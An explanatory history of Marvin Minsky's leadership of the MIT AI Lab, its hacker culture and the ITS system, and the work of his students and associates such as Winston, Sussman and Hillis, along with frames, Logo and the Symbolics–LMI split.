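# Marvin Minsky's influence on his students and on the culture of MIT AI research

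## How did Minsky and Papert run the MIT AI Lab?

Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) was an American mathematician and computer scientist who helped found artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do. He earned a physics degree at Harvard in 1950 and a doctorate at Princeton in 1954, and IEEE Computer Society's *Marvin Lee Minsky* places him on the MIT faculty from 1958 until his death. He started MIT's AI Group with John McCarthy and led it with Seymour Papert while it became the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, or AI Lab. Most of what is known about how Minsky and Papert led it comes from the recollections of people who were there and enjoyed it, often recorded decades later. Minsky warned in 1983 that his own memory was "as treacherous as anyone's".

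### The ideas and the machines

The group worked mainly in symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and descriptions and programs intelligence as operations on them. Minsky had started with neural networks, in which many simple connected units learn as the strengths of their connections change. MIT Technology Review's *Marvin Minsky Reflects on a Life in AI* recounts that he built SNARC, a learning network made of vacuum tubes, in 1951 and turned to symbols soon afterwards. In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972*, Minsky and Papert (1971) complained of a past "preoccupation with perceptrons", the best-known neural networks of the day, and thought the fashion for putting all reasoning into one consistent logic was almost as harmful. They preferred to write much of a program's knowledge as procedures. For example, "If there are no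 cars coming, cross the road" is awkward to write as a logical formula but easy to write as a routine that looks left, looks right, and crosses if it has seen no car.

Much of this work took place in the blocks world, a simplified setting of toy blocks on a table where the group studied vision, language and planning together. A user could tell a program by the graduate student Terry Winograd that a steeple is a stack of two cubes and a pyramid, and the program would turn that definition into a plan to find a cube, put another on it, and put the pyramid on top. If something already sat on the first cube, the program used general rules about support to clear it away and find room for it, so nobody had to write that step into every plan. In the vision work, Minsky and Papert (1973), in *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, dated the first camera-guided tower-building to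 1965–66, with well-lit blocks that did not hide one another. By 1971 the system could examine a pile of partly hidden blocks, take it apart and rebuild it in mirror image.

All this needed a different way of using computers. In the 1950s MIT's programmers handed punched cards to operators, who ran the jobs in batches and returned the results hours later. Timesharing lets several people work at terminals at once, because the computer switches among them fast enough to respond to each directly. McCarthy set out the idea in a memo dated 1 January 1959. The fullest account of what followed is *A Marriage of Convenience* (Chiou, Music and colleagues, 2001), a rough draft that four MIT students wrote for a course. Its judgements are uneven, but it includes useful interviews with Minsky and many of the other participants. Jerome Saltzer, who worked on MIT's large timesharing systems, told the students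 that batch processing was "death on AI programming", because debugging an AI program took a dozen exchanges with the computer an hour and the operators allowed about one a day.

### From AI Group to AI Lab

According to Joel Moses, who later joined as one of Minsky's graduate students, the AI Group began when Minsky and McCarthy met the director of MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics in a corridor, asked him to fund a group on artificial intelligence, and received the $50,000 they requested. Moses dated this to about 1958, and the 1971 proposal also gives 1958. Chiou and colleagues give 1959, which is now the usual date.

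The sources disagree about when McCarthy left for Stanford. *An Interview with John McCarthy* (McCarthy, 1989) and the student history both give 1962, while Minsky gave 1963 in one account and "around 1964" in another. All of these accounts were given later, but McCarthy is the better witness to his own move, and 1962 fits the circumstances that Chiou and colleagues describe. A committee under McCarthy had recommended that MIT acquire a large timesharing computer, the university's president asked for another study of demand, and McCarthy accepted Stanford's offer.

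Papert arrived in 1963. He was a South African mathematician who had spent five years in Geneva with the psychologist Jean Piaget, studying how children's thinking develops. That same year Robert Fano, an MIT engineer, founded Project MAC, a large computing project funded by ARPA, the US defence research agency. The first contract was worth $2.2 million. The AI Group joined the project and had a guaranteed third of the budget. Chiou and colleagues write that this multiplied the group's funding a hundredfold. By Moses's figure the increase was closer to fifteenfold, since a third of the contract is about $730,000. Minsky remembered "a million dollars a year".

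The terms of the funding were as unusual as the amount. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran ARPA's computing office, had taught Minsky psychology, and former students of the MIT researchers succeeded him in Washington. In *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition of the Early MIT Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky called the result a golden age in which the group followed its own scientific directions "without compromise" for a decade. Few laboratories could have sustained the loose management described below without such a sponsor.

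By the end of the 1960s the group had outgrown its place in Project MAC. Saltzer recalled that Multics, Project MAC's timesharing system, was "soaking up all of the money". In a 1970 memo Minsky warned that his group faced "self-inundation" for lack of space, and in another he threatened to ask ARPA to separate the group's funds from Project MAC's. The group separated from Project MAC that year. The October 1971 proposal describes the AI Lab as independent "for the past year" and explains that the group had grown too large and complex to do without its own administration. Patrick Winston, who was finishing his doctorate at the time of the split, told the student historians that the graduate students "hardly even noticed".

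Winston became director in 1972, two years after that doctorate. Minsky said in 1983 that the change was made because ARPA had begun trying to influence the content of proposals, and Winston could deal with this while he and Papert could not. In 2011 he remembered asking Winston to be "co-director", which may reflect how he liked to think of the job more than the actual title.

Sources disagree on how long Papert shared the direction of the lab. Minsky said a decade. Chiou and colleagues say the two men managed the group until 1970, while the IEEE biography lists only Minsky as director from 1968 to 1972. The lab's own papers support the longer partnership. *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) lists both men at the head of the staff, and both signed the proposals of 1971 and June 1973. The second proposal came after Winston had taken over, about a decade after Papert arrived.

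### Two directors, neither of them a manager

Minsky and Papert shared decisions the same way Minsky and McCarthy had in the early years. "There wasn't any director," Minsky said of his time with McCarthy. When someone came in with a question, whichever of the two was there that day answered yes or no. They did not always give the same answer, but each could predict fairly well how the other would think. Minsky met Papert at a conference in England where both happened to present the same mathematics, and he said in *The great benefit of having a co-director* that they would have answered most questions alike. When Minsky could not make up his mind, he went home and Papert decided.

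Minsky did this partly for convenience, but also because he believed that the sole director of a laboratory loses touch with the science after a few years and becomes a liability. Winston had to take the work over, so his account is a useful check on Minsky's. He agrees on the facts but is less kind, saying that the two men had "neither the talent nor the interest in management".

Russell Noftsker, an engineer, handled most of the daily administration, including ordering equipment and filling in forms. Minsky wrote that he "also could read scientific minds". For a long time Minsky seems not to have noticed how much others were doing. In *How things got done at the AI lab*, Minsky (2011) described mentioning that something ought to happen and then finding that it had happened. Former students told him only later that McCarthy, Noftsker or the hacker Tom Knight had been persuading people behind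 the scenes, and he called his earlier impression an illusion. His admission is a reason to be cautious about accounts of a lab that ran itself.

Minsky was also more involved in administration than he liked to suggest. His 1970 memos about space and money show that he fought hard for his group's resources. Knight remembered him as "remarkably effective at fighting the bureaucracy" and said he would probably find a way to do something if there was even a plausible case for it. He also shielded his staff. When a Project MAC administrator found beer cans in the rubbish and pointed out that MIT forbade drinking in the lab, Minsky replied with a straight face that they were microwave antennas. When the hacker Stewart Nelson got into trouble for tampering with the telephone system, Minsky persuaded his friend Ed Fredkin to give him a job. Fano sometimes had to do the scolding that the group's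 own directors left undone.

### Graduate students and hackers

The group included graduate researchers and hackers. The graduate researchers wrote theses on vision, language and the representation of knowledge, mostly on the eighth floor of the building at Technology Square. The hackers, which in the lab meant programmers devoted to building and improving computer systems, worked on the ninth floor beside the machines. Many were undergraduates, and some had dropped out. A good number came from the Tech Model Railroad Club, where they had learned to love complicated switching systems, and from the Research Laboratory of Electronics, where Jack Dennis had let them sit alone at an interactive computer. They had already formed their habits when they arrived, and Minsky gave them machines, salaries and freedom.

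People joined the lab informally. Gerald Sussman, whom Minsky hired after finding him at one of the group's computers, recalled that interested people turned up and played with the equipment, and "if they were good they just sort of got staffed". Moses said that Minsky "put the undergraduates in charge of everything". For example, Sussman was still a freshman when he sat on the committee that chose the manufacturer of a core memory of about a megabyte, an enormous amount for the 1960s. The memory eventually cost $400,000, which was eight times the grant with which the group had begun and more than half of its share of Project MAC's first contract. Few university laboratories gave first-year students any voice in a purchase of that size, though Sussman was only one member of the committee, and Chiou and colleagues cite no document for the story.

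The hackers and graduate students did not always get on. Some hackers thought the graduate students were ignorant of the machines they theorised about. Some graduate students resented David Silver, who began visiting the lab regularly at fourteen and got unscientific methods to work where theirs had failed. Knight thought the two groups had different motives: "you can either worry about the recognition or worry about having fun". But the groups were never fully separate. Below the two directors, the 1969 progress report names 53 people in one alphabetical list, with hackers such as Richard Greenblatt and Bill Gosper among doctoral students such as Winston and Winograd. It describes Greenblatt's programs for finding lines in pictures alongside the thesis work on vision. Krakauer, a graduate student on the same list, once asked Nelson for help with a few clumsy instructions. Nelson reworked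 the whole page of code, making it a third shorter and twice as fast.

### ITS, or the culture as software

These habits shaped the operating system the group wrote in 1967. Multics was running late and the existing systems could not support the group's robots and cameras, so Minsky concluded that the group needed its own timesharing system. The hackers were the only people who could write it, but they hated the idea because they saw timesharing as a poor substitute for giving everyone a computer. Minsky did not order them to write it. Fredkin spent months persuading Greenblatt and, according to lab legend, calmed a furious Nelson by promising that the machine would still serve one user at a time late at night. Greenblatt and Nelson then wrote the core in a few weeks, and Computer History Wiki's *Incompatible Timesharing System* dates the first working version to July 1967. Knight chose the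 name Incompatible Timesharing System as a joke on the Compatible Timesharing System (CTSS), which the rest of Project MAC was using.

The Incompatible Timesharing System, or ITS, had no passwords. Any user could open, change or delete any file, and the designers wanted people to read one another's programs and fix any faults they found. A user could see who else was working, switch to that person's terminal and watch, or join in. Users could also run several programs at once and type while the system was still printing a reply. ITS protected programs from one another. If one program interrupted another during a request to the operating system, ITS either completed the request or let the program resume it cleanly afterwards, so a programmer could stop and inspect running code without corrupting it. Eastlake (1972), in *ITS Status Report*, described the system as "tailored to its special requirements",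 meaning those of the AI Lab's own computers.

Fernando Corbató, who led the design of CTSS and Multics, by contrast thought of the computer as a utility like electricity, which hundreds of unconnected people should be able to use without harming one another. On CTSS each user had a private directory, and nobody else could read a file without its owner's permission. Multics checked every request for a file against a list of the people allowed to use it. Three designers, one each from MIT, Bell Laboratories and General Electric, had to approve changes to the system itself, and the programmers had a manual of about 3,000 pages before they began.

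Corbató said that the AI Group had made "a self-serving response" with ITS and deliberately built, "in effect, a clubhouse system", though he granted that it spared them a long wait. The hackers replied that he had his priorities backwards. Knight said that CTSS wasted people's time to make the computer's job easier, and that the real choice was between giving each user an excellent experience and serving more users. He was just as scornful of how the Multics programmers handled crashes. They printed the contents of memory, which could take two hours, and read through the printout, while at the AI Group someone opened the debugger on the spot and looked for the cause. Not all of Knight's colleagues shared his contempt. Moses, who did his research on CTSS, said he "had nothing against" it.

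The two sides disagree little about the facts. ITS served a club, and its openness worked because the members knew one another. Its designers reasoned that nobody would take pride in breaking into a system without locks, and the student history reports that no one maliciously destroyed another user's files. But the same hackers enjoyed breaking into CTSS and pushing lists of its users' passwords under an administrator's door, so their restraint on ITS would not have protected strangers. ITS also worked well, and Knight and Sussman both remembered it running for months at a time on unreliable hardware.

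Multics reached the wider public Corbató had designed it for. Saltzer (1973), in *CSR Division Annual Progress Report, July, 1972 -- June, 1973*, announced that Honeywell would sell it as a standard product, and its access controls later appealed to military and government customers. Yet when Project MAC's researchers turned from building Multics to studying computers, they found that a shared utility did not suit them either. Saltzer said "you need your own" to do that kind of research.

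## What did Winston, Sussman and Hillis learn from Minsky, and what did they build?

Minsky's influence on individuals is easier to check than his management of the lab, because MIT recorded who supervised each thesis. The Mathematics Genealogy Project, a public database of doctorates, lists 37 doctoral students for him and 2,024 academic descendants, a count that includes his students, their students and so on. His students include Joel Moses, who wrote programs that do calculus, and Berthold Horn, who worked on machine vision. More than half of the descendants, 1,061, come through Manuel Blum, who finished his doctorate in 1964 and became known for his work in the theory of computation rather than AI.

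The list contains mistakes. It includes Sussman, but MIT's library record of his *A computational model of skill acquisition* (1973) lists Papert as the adviser. It also includes Hillis with the date 1981, the year of *Active Touch Sensing* (1981), a master's thesis that Minsky did supervise. Hillis received his doctorate four years later for *The Connection Machine* (Hillis, 1985), and Sussman signed its title page as supervisor. The entry for Austin is also doubtful, because a catalogue record of *A computational theory of physical skill* (1976) lists Papert and not Minsky.

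Of the three, only Winston was Minsky's doctoral student, as the library record of Winston's *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970) confirms. Sussman and Hillis were protégés whom Minsky taught, hired and sponsored. The distinction affects the count of Minsky's academic descendants, because 248 of his supposed descendants come through Sussman. It matters less for assessing his influence, since Minsky and Papert ran the lab together and a student of one saw a good deal of the other.

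### How he supervised

Winston spent his first terms as a graduate student studying neuroanatomy, psychology and control theory without settling on anything. Then he wandered into one of Minsky's lectures and felt he was hearing "a genius thinking out loud". A few months later he wrote a vague thesis proposal about analysing scenes, with a twenty-word footnote on learning from the differences between descriptions. Minsky leafed through it, stopped at the footnote and remarked to Papert, "Well, this learning hack looks interesting." Winston dropped the rest of the proposal and wrote his thesis on the idea in the footnote.

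Hillis came to MIT as a freshman determined to meet Minsky, and eventually found him in the basement, where Minsky was building a new kind of computer at night with a few assistants. Too shy to introduce himself, Hillis looked through the circuit drawings in the room, noticed an error in one, and pointed it out. "Well, fix it," Minsky said. Hillis found the tools and rewired the machine. Minsky gave him something else to fix, and after a while seemed to assume that Hillis worked for him. Hillis later decided that Minsky usually hired people this way, paying attention to those who did something useful among the many who hung around saying clever things.

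David Luckham, who worked with McCarthy and Minsky from 1959 to 1962, called them "the world's laziest teachers" in a comment on Hassler's *Marvin Minsky's Legacy of Students and Ideas*, and said he had avoided writing a thesis with either. He repeated a story he had heard that the two once left a student's thesis unread until they were outside the room for the oral defence, and then realised they could not accept it. He seemed to remember that they accepted it anyway. He added that Minsky was more diligent than McCarthy and had given him thoughtful advice about a job offer.

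These accounts can be reconciled. In both admiring stories, Minsky gives the student a few seconds of attention and one good suggestion. Winston and Hillis agreed that he often interrupted people who were explaining an idea, guessed what it was, and guessed something better. That suited confident students who could do the rest alone, but it didn't replace reading a draft. The admirers were also writing for his eightieth birthday, and Luckham had known him several years before either of them did.

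Minsky could be patient when the subject interested him. In *Marvin Minsky's intellectual generosity*, a 2016 recording, Hillis described how, as a freshman, he asked Minsky why e^(iπ) equals −1. Minsky first explained it geometrically. Multiplying a number by e^(ix) rotates it by the angle x in the complex plane, so an angle of π is a half turn, which takes 1 to −1. When Hillis said he understood, Minsky told him he didn't, because he understood it in only one way, and explained it again using infinite series. The series for e^(ix) is 1 + ix − x²/2! − ix³/3! + …, in which the real terms add up to cos x and the imaginary terms to i sin x. At x = π this again gives −1. Hillis said that Minsky "taught me to think", and he learned from this exchange that people don't understand something until they understand it in more than one way.

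### Winston's arch

Winston's footnote grew into a thesis on how a program could learn a concept such as "arch" from a few examples. His program built an explicit description of each scene of toy blocks, in the form of a network whose nodes stood for blocks and whose links stood for relations such as "supports", "touches" and "is a kind of". It learned by comparing one network with another, rather than by adjusting numerical weights as a perceptron does.

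A teacher first shows the program an arch made of two upright bricks with a third lying across them. The program describes the scene as fully as it can, but cannot determine which parts of the description matter. The teacher then shows it the same three bricks with the crosspiece on the ground, and tells it that this is not an arch. The only difference between the two descriptions is that the uprights no longer support the crosspiece, so that must be why the second scene is not an arch. The program changes "the uprights support the crosspiece" to "the uprights *must* support the crosspiece".

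Next the teacher pushes the uprights together until they touch, and again says this is not an arch. The new scene has a relation that the first arch lacked, so the program adds the condition that the uprights *must not* touch. Finally the teacher shows a real arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick, so the program loosens its description to accept any crosspiece in a category that covers both bricks and wedges.

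Winston called the rejected scenes near misses. Each differs from the concept in so few ways that the program can tell why it was rejected. If the teacher had moved the crosspiece and pushed the uprights together in the same scene, the program would have had to guess which change mattered. Murdock (1997) summarizes the main claim of *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples* as the effectiveness of "a carefully selected set of positive and negative examples". The need for careful selection is also the method's weakness, because much of the intelligence is the teacher's. The program could discover that uprights must not touch only because Winston had already given it a way to describe touching.

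Winston credited Minsky with choosing the problem. Winston's thesis built partly on the technical work of two older students, Adolfo Guzmán, whose program sorted the lines of a drawing into separate objects, and Thomas Evans, whose program solved geometric analogies by comparing descriptions of figures. Minsky had supervised both, so some of his influence on the thesis was indirect. Minsky and Papert also wrote about the subject in their *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971), which has sections on learning by building descriptions and learning by being taught.

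Winston directed the AI Lab for 25 years, until Rodney Brooks succeeded him in 1997. He became a celebrated lecturer and wrote a widely used AI textbook and, with Horn, a textbook on the programming language Lisp. As director, he probably did more than Minsky to keep the lab going, with an administrative patience he thought Minsky lacked.

### Sussman and the uses of error

The best-known story about Minsky as a teacher concerns Sussman. In Steven Levy's book *Hackers* (1984), Sussman tells Minsky that his program uses a randomising technique because he does not want the machine to start with preconceived notions. Minsky replies that it has them anyway, and Sussman just does not know what they are. A later version, which hackers usually attribute to Hillis, turns the exchange into a mock Zen parable. In it, Sussman is training a randomly wired neural network to play noughts and crosses, and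 Minsky shuts his eyes "so that the room will be empty".

Levy's version makes the technical point more clearly than the parable, though the parable is funnier. A random starting arrangement still makes some things easy to learn and others hard, but the programmer no longer chooses which. Sussman's later work fits this advice well, since he gave his programs explicit knowledge and made them record why they did each thing. When he spoke to Chiou and colleagues in 2001, however, he credited Minsky more simply with deciding to "encourage very smart people to play" and buying the toys.

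Sussman's thesis program, HACKER, learned to solve blocks-world problems the way Sussman thought he wrote programs, by getting them nearly right and then debugging them. According to Sussman's abstract, it kept an "Answer Library" of procedures, indexed by the kinds of problem they solved. Given a problem, it first looked there for a suitable procedure. If it found none, it wrote one from general knowledge about blocks and programming.

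HACKER then ran the new procedure, checking that each step achieved its purpose and that later steps did not undo the result. When something went wrong, it stopped and compared what had happened with each step's purpose to classify the bug. For example, preparing for one goal might have undone another that the program had already achieved. HACKER had a type of repair for each type of bug, such as changing the order of two steps. It patched the procedure and tried again, and it could generalise a successful procedure and add it to the library. Bugs were therefore useful because they revealed gaps in the program's knowledge of its task.

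HACKER could repair a plan that took its goals in the wrong order. Suppose blocks A, B and C are all on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A program that takes the goals in that order puts A on B, then has to take A off again before it can move B. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County show such a plan with eight steps. Reversing the goals cuts it to four: pick up B, put it on C, pick up A, put it on B.

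Now suppose that C starts on top of A, with B beside them on the table. The goals are the same.

| Order of goals | What happens |
|---|---|
| A on B, then B on C | C comes off A and A goes onto B. B now has A on top of it, so the program must undo the first goal to move B. |
| B on C, then A on B | B goes onto C, which is still on A. A is now at the bottom of the pile, so the program must take B off C to reach it. |
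| The two goals interleaved | C goes onto the table, B goes onto C, and A goes onto B. |

Neither order of the goals works. Dyer points out in *CS 540 Lecture Notes* that the first and last moves of the successful plan belong to the goal of getting A onto B, while the moves between them belong to the other goal. Tate (1975) traced the trouble to HACKER's assumption, shared with the earlier planning program STRIPS, that a planner can achieve its goals one after another. Researchers named the three-block problem, which HACKER handled badly, the Sussman anomaly. It was Sussman's most lasting contribution to planning and became a standard test for planners that can interleave their goals.

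Sussman's next important work owed more to his colleagues than to Minsky. Carl Hewitt, another researcher at the lab, had designed Planner, a language in which the programmer states goals and the system searches for ways to reach them, backing up automatically when a choice fails. Sussman helped write a working version of part of it. He came to dislike the automatic backing up, and he and Drew McDermott designed Conniver, which let the programmer control it. Sussman wrote HACKER in Conniver.

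Hewitt then proposed that all computation could consist of independent "actors" sending one another messages. In 1975 Sussman and his student Guy Steele wrote a small version of McCarthy's language Lisp to understand this proposal. They gave it both actors and functions that remember the variables in force where the programmer defined them. When they examined the finished interpreter, they found that the code for running an actor was identical to the code for running a function. They kept the functions, and the language became Scheme.

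Sussman and Harold Abelson used Scheme to teach MIT's introductory programming course, and with Julie Sussman they turned the course into *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs* (1985). MIT taught from the book for decades. It treats a program primarily as a way of expressing and organising ideas. The preface opens with a passage in which Minsky compares the computer to a violin and argues that programming is a good way to express ideas that their author does not yet fully understand. Minsky's influence on Sussman is plainer in this attitude to programming than in Scheme itself, which came from Steele, Hewitt and McCarthy as well as Sussman.

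### Hillis and the Connection Machine

Hillis's master's thesis was about a robot finger. The fingertip had 256 pressure sensors in a square centimetre, separated in one version by the mesh of a nylon stocking. A program used the finger to press and roll small fasteners such as screws, washers and cotter pins, guessed what the finger was touching, then chose further tests to check its guess. Hillis declined to score each guess with a single number because that "throws away too much information, too quickly". Minsky might have made the same objection. Hillis also remarked in passing that a large AI system ought to compare its guesses in parallel, as Scott Fahlman had proposed. His acknowledgements name about twenty people and end with "most importantly, Marvin Minsky".

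That remark led to his main work. Many AI programs stored knowledge as a semantic network, a set of nodes for concepts joined by links for relations. If one link records that my apple is an apple, and another that apples are red, a program can infer that my apple is red. In an AI Lab memo of September 1981, *The Connection Machine (Computer Architecture for the New Wave)*, Hillis pointed out that an ordinary computer follows such links one at a time, so programs "become slow as they become smart". Programs with a few hundred facts already took minutes to make decisions they needed to make in seconds, and with a few million facts they would take years.

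Faster components would not solve this. Hillis calculated that a supercomputer squeezed into a six-inch cube would still need about a nanosecond to send a signal across itself, which would make it less than a hundred times faster than existing machines. The design itself was wasteful, because an ordinary computer has one processor and a large memory, nearly all of which is idle at any moment. Hillis proposed giving every small piece of memory its own simple processor, and then giving every concept in the network a processor of its own.

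The memo shows how such a machine would find all the red things in its memory. It puts one mark on everything linked directly to "red" and a second mark on everything linked directly to some other colour. The first mark then spreads from each class to its members, such as from apples to crab-apples, skipping anything that carries the second mark. All the processors work at once, so the time depends on the number of levels of classes and hardly at all on the number of facts stored. In his doctoral thesis, Hillis compared parallel and ordinary methods on a similar task, finding the shortest path between two points in a network of 10,000 points with about 100 links each. The parallel method needs about six steps, while an ordinary program took about an hour on a VAX minicomputer.

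The prototype in the thesis had 65,536 processors, each with 4,096 bits of memory, for a total of 32 megabytes. A conventional computer sent the same instruction to every processor, and each one carried it out or ignored it depending on its own state. A single processor could do little alone. Each had room for only about three connections, so a concept with many links needed a tree of processors.

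The hard part was letting any processor send a message to any other. Hillis wrote in 1981 that the best-connected arrangement, a many-dimensional cube or hypercube, would be difficult or impossible to wire for a million processors, and he proposed a folded grid. The machine he built was small enough to use a hypercube. Computer History Museum's *The Connection Machine* describes 4,096 chips with 16 processors each, joined in a 12-dimensional hypercube. Each chip has an address of twelve binary digits and a direct wire to the twelve chips whose addresses differ from its own in one digit. Each step takes a message to a chip whose address matches the destination's in one more digit, so the message arrives in at most 12 steps, compared with up to 126 on a plain grid of 64 by 64 chips.

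The museum states that Hillis based the machine on the human brain, and the design also resembles the Society of Mind, Minsky's theory that intelligence arises from many simple processes. Hillis used the brain as proof that slow parts can think quickly if there are enough of them, but he wrote that he had first developed the architecture to run Fahlman's programs. Fahlman's *A System for Representing and Using Real-World Knowledge* had already described a network of small parallel processors controlled by an ordinary computer. The idea of passing marks through a network went back to Ross Quillian in 1968. Hillis also credited Hewitt for computing by messages, Tom Knight for a way to move data closer to where the machine needed it, and Carl Feynman for the method of keeping the trees balanced. In the memo's main argument, Hillis named Minsky as one of nine people whose theories suited parallel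 hardware.

Hillis credited Minsky personally with educating him and bringing him into the scientific world. In Web of Stories' *The great people surrounding Marvin Minsky*, he recalled that Minsky took him to a NASA planning conference, probably while Hillis was still an undergraduate, and brought Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, onto his thesis committee. Hillis's own memo discusses several earlier parallel machines, so he did not invent "the concept of parallel computers" while working under Minsky, contrary to the biographical note beside the recording.

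Minsky also helped turn the thesis into a product. In 1983 he co-founded Thinking Machines Corporation with Hillis and Sheryl Handler, who ran it. With money from DARPA, as ARPA was by then called, the company had a version with 16,000 processors working by the end of 1984 and the full machine by November 1985. It put the machine on sale in April 1986.

Most customers wanted Connection Machines for work other than common-sense reasoning, such as stock trading and simulating the flow of fluids, though some used them for AI. This work needed fast arithmetic on long numbers, which the original one-bit processors did poorly. The company added arithmetic chips to the second model, and in 1991 it replaced the one-bit processors with a smaller number of standard commercial ones. It sold at least 70 machines, including one of the later models to the National Security Agency, before it failed in 1994.

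## What spread from the lab, and who objected to its culture?

Minsky's ideas also reached many people he never taught. One of the most influential ideas was the frame, which he introduced in the 1974 AI Lab memo *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*.

### Frames and defaults

A frame is a data structure for a familiar kind of situation. It has slots for the things the situation usually involves, and each slot holds a default value until a fact replaces it. Winston (2016) noted in *Marvin L. Minsky (1927–2016)* that the defaults often come from a hierarchy of classes, so a frame for a child's birthday party can inherit the defaults for parties in general.

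The birthday party was one of Minsky's examples. Jack invites Jane to his party. She wonders whether he would like a kite, goes to her room and shakes her piggy bank, which makes no sound. Any child understands that Jane wants to give Jack the kite and cannot afford it, although the storyteller mentions neither a present nor money. A program with a frame for such parties could draw the same conclusions.

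| Slot | Default | After the story |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes | Sunday best | Sunday best |
| Present | Something the host will like, which the guest must buy | A kite, if Jane can find the money |
| Games | Hide and seek | Hide and seek |
| Food | Cake and ice cream | Cake and ice cream |

Minsky proposed that the frame also list the problems that usually come with the situation, such as whether the host will like the present and how the guest will pay for it. Jane's question about the kite matches the first problem and her silent piggy bank the second. The other slots keep their defaults, so the program can predict what the children will eat. If it is then told that Jack's family served only fruit, it replaces the cake and drops anything it had inferred from the cake, such as candles.

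Ordinary logic does not allow that last step. A conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when another premise is added, a property logicians call monotonicity. Minsky attacked monotonicity in an appendix to the memo, along with logic's requirement of consistency and the inefficiency of programs that reason by proof.

Several logicians treated Minsky's complaint as a problem to solve. In 1980 McCarthy, Raymond Reiter, and the team of Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle each published a formal system in which a new fact can overturn an old conclusion. In Reiter's system, a rule might state that if x is a bird, and nothing known rules out that x flies, then x flies. Given only that Tweety is a bird, a program concludes that Tweety flies. If the program is also given that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins do not fly, it can no longer apply the rule. This research on nonmonotonic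 reasoning became a field of its own. Minsky's memo, which he had meant to turn people away from logic, helped lead to a more flexible logic. It was not the only cause, since McCarthy had been struggling with related problems since the 1960s.

### The Society of Mind

Minsky and Papert began the Society of Mind together. Minsky traced it to their attempts in the 1960s to make a robot build with children's blocks, a task that needed far more separate skills than they had expected. In a 2011 recording, *Seymour Papert goes in a different direction*, he recalled that they then wanted to know how a mind manages so many resources without letting one dominate the rest.

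In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky called the theory's simple processes agents, none of them intelligent, and described how they might guide a child building a tower. An agent called Builder only switches on three others, which start the tower, add blocks and decide when to stop. The agent that adds blocks relies on others to find a block, pick it up and put it in place. None of them has a concept of a tower. Another agent, Wrecker, works to knock the tower down. Builder and Wrecker both belong to a larger agent, Play. Minsky suggested that while they conflict, Play weakens against rivals such as Eat, so the child may leave the blocks and look for food.

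The book contains many such mechanisms but only sketches most of them, which makes the theory as a whole hard to test. Minsky's students turned parts of it into programs. Doug Riecken, who had earlier written a program that composed music, built an assistant for electronic meetings in 1994 that combined several kinds of reasoning. Nicholas Cassimatis (2002) made specialised modules, each with its own way of representing the world, work on the same question at the same time. In Push Singh's program (2005), simulated people helped each other build a table, while "critics" switched to another way of thinking when they detected particular kinds of failure. These programs showed that a computer could use some of the mechanisms, but not that people do.

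### Logo and Drexler

By Minsky's account, Papert wanted to check their theories by watching how children learn, and in the early 1970s the two began to work more separately. Papert had started earlier, in 1967, when he, Wallace Feurzeig and Cynthia Solomon designed Logo, a programming language for children, at the Cambridge firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman.

Logo's best-known feature is the turtle, a small robot or a mark on a screen that draws a line as it moves. A child who wants a triangle with equal sides might tell it three times to go forward 100 steps and turn right 60 degrees, because each corner of the triangle measures 60 degrees. The turtle draws half a hexagon instead. By walking the path, the child can discover that the turtle has to turn through the outside angle of each corner, which is 120 degrees, and that three such turns add up to a full circle. Papert had learned from Piaget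 that children build their own understanding, and he wanted them to investigate their mistakes, an approach similar to the one Sussman built into HACKER.

Minsky credited Papert with this work, saying that he "pioneered that area" and found that ten-year-olds could write complicated programs within hours. In another recording Minsky said that Winston took over Papert's role at the lab when Papert turned to education, which suggests a reason for the change of directors besides the trouble with ARPA. Others have given Minsky more credit. Greenspun (2016), in *Marvin Minsky 1927-2016 the death of a skeptic*, counted Logo as evidence of Minsky's skill as an adviser, though he added that Hal Abelson had done most to promote it. The biographical note beside Minsky's recording credits him with the first Logo turtle, but the same website's note on Hillis was unreliable. Minsky helped found a company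 that sold Logo, but Papert and his collaborators were mainly responsible for the language and the theory of learning behind it.

Among Minsky's doctoral students, Eric Drexler wrote most directly about the risks of AI. He is best known for proposing machines that would build things molecule by molecule, which was the subject of his 1991 thesis. Minsky wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler's popular book on the idea. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that very capable AI could be many separate services, each with a limited task, rather than a single agent pursuing its own goals. This resembles Minsky's Society of Mind, but the resemblance does not show that Drexler got the argument from Minsky.

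### From the lab to the GNU Project

The lab's working habits also spread through Richard Stallman. Noftsker hired him in the early 1970s, when Stallman came looking for documentation of ITS and found none. In *The Road to GNU*, Stallman (1983) described hackers who broke open the office of any professor who locked up a terminal, and who let strangers use the computers in the hope that a few would become hackers themselves. He summed up their attitude as "If you can do a good job, go right ahead—whoever you are."

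Stallman's best-known program, the text editor Emacs, grew out of these habits. The lab's old editor let users save a series of commands and run it again. Stallman let them attach such a series to any key, and soon people all over the lab were writing their own commands, sharing them and improving one another's. After about two years, Guy Steele proposed combining the best of them in one editor. Stallman gave Emacs away on condition that people send back their improvements.

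The sharing broke down over the Lisp machine, a personal computer that Greenblatt, Knight and others at the lab had designed to run large Lisp programs. Around 1980 its developers split between two companies, Greenblatt's Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) and Noftsker's Symbolics. Both companies and the lab shared one operating system until March 1982. Stallman then spent much of the next two years writing his own versions of Symbolics' improvements so that the lab and LMI could have them.

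Dan Weinreb, a founder of Symbolics, disputed much of this history. His *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* answers later versions of the story, but the main points were already in the 1983 essay.

| | Stallman | Weinreb |
|---|---|---|
| Why there were two companies | Greenblatt brought in Noftsker, who then dropped him and took the other hackers | Greenblatt wanted no outside investors and wanted to be chief executive, and his colleagues doubted that he could run a company |
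| Who left the lab | Symbolics hired almost everyone it could, then forced LMI's people out of MIT with complaints about conflicts of interest | Symbolics took four full-time staff and one half-time, and the same people would have left for a single company |
| Why the sharing ended | Symbolics issued an ultimatum in order to ruin LMI | The restriction was part of MIT's licence agreement, and LMI had signed the same one |
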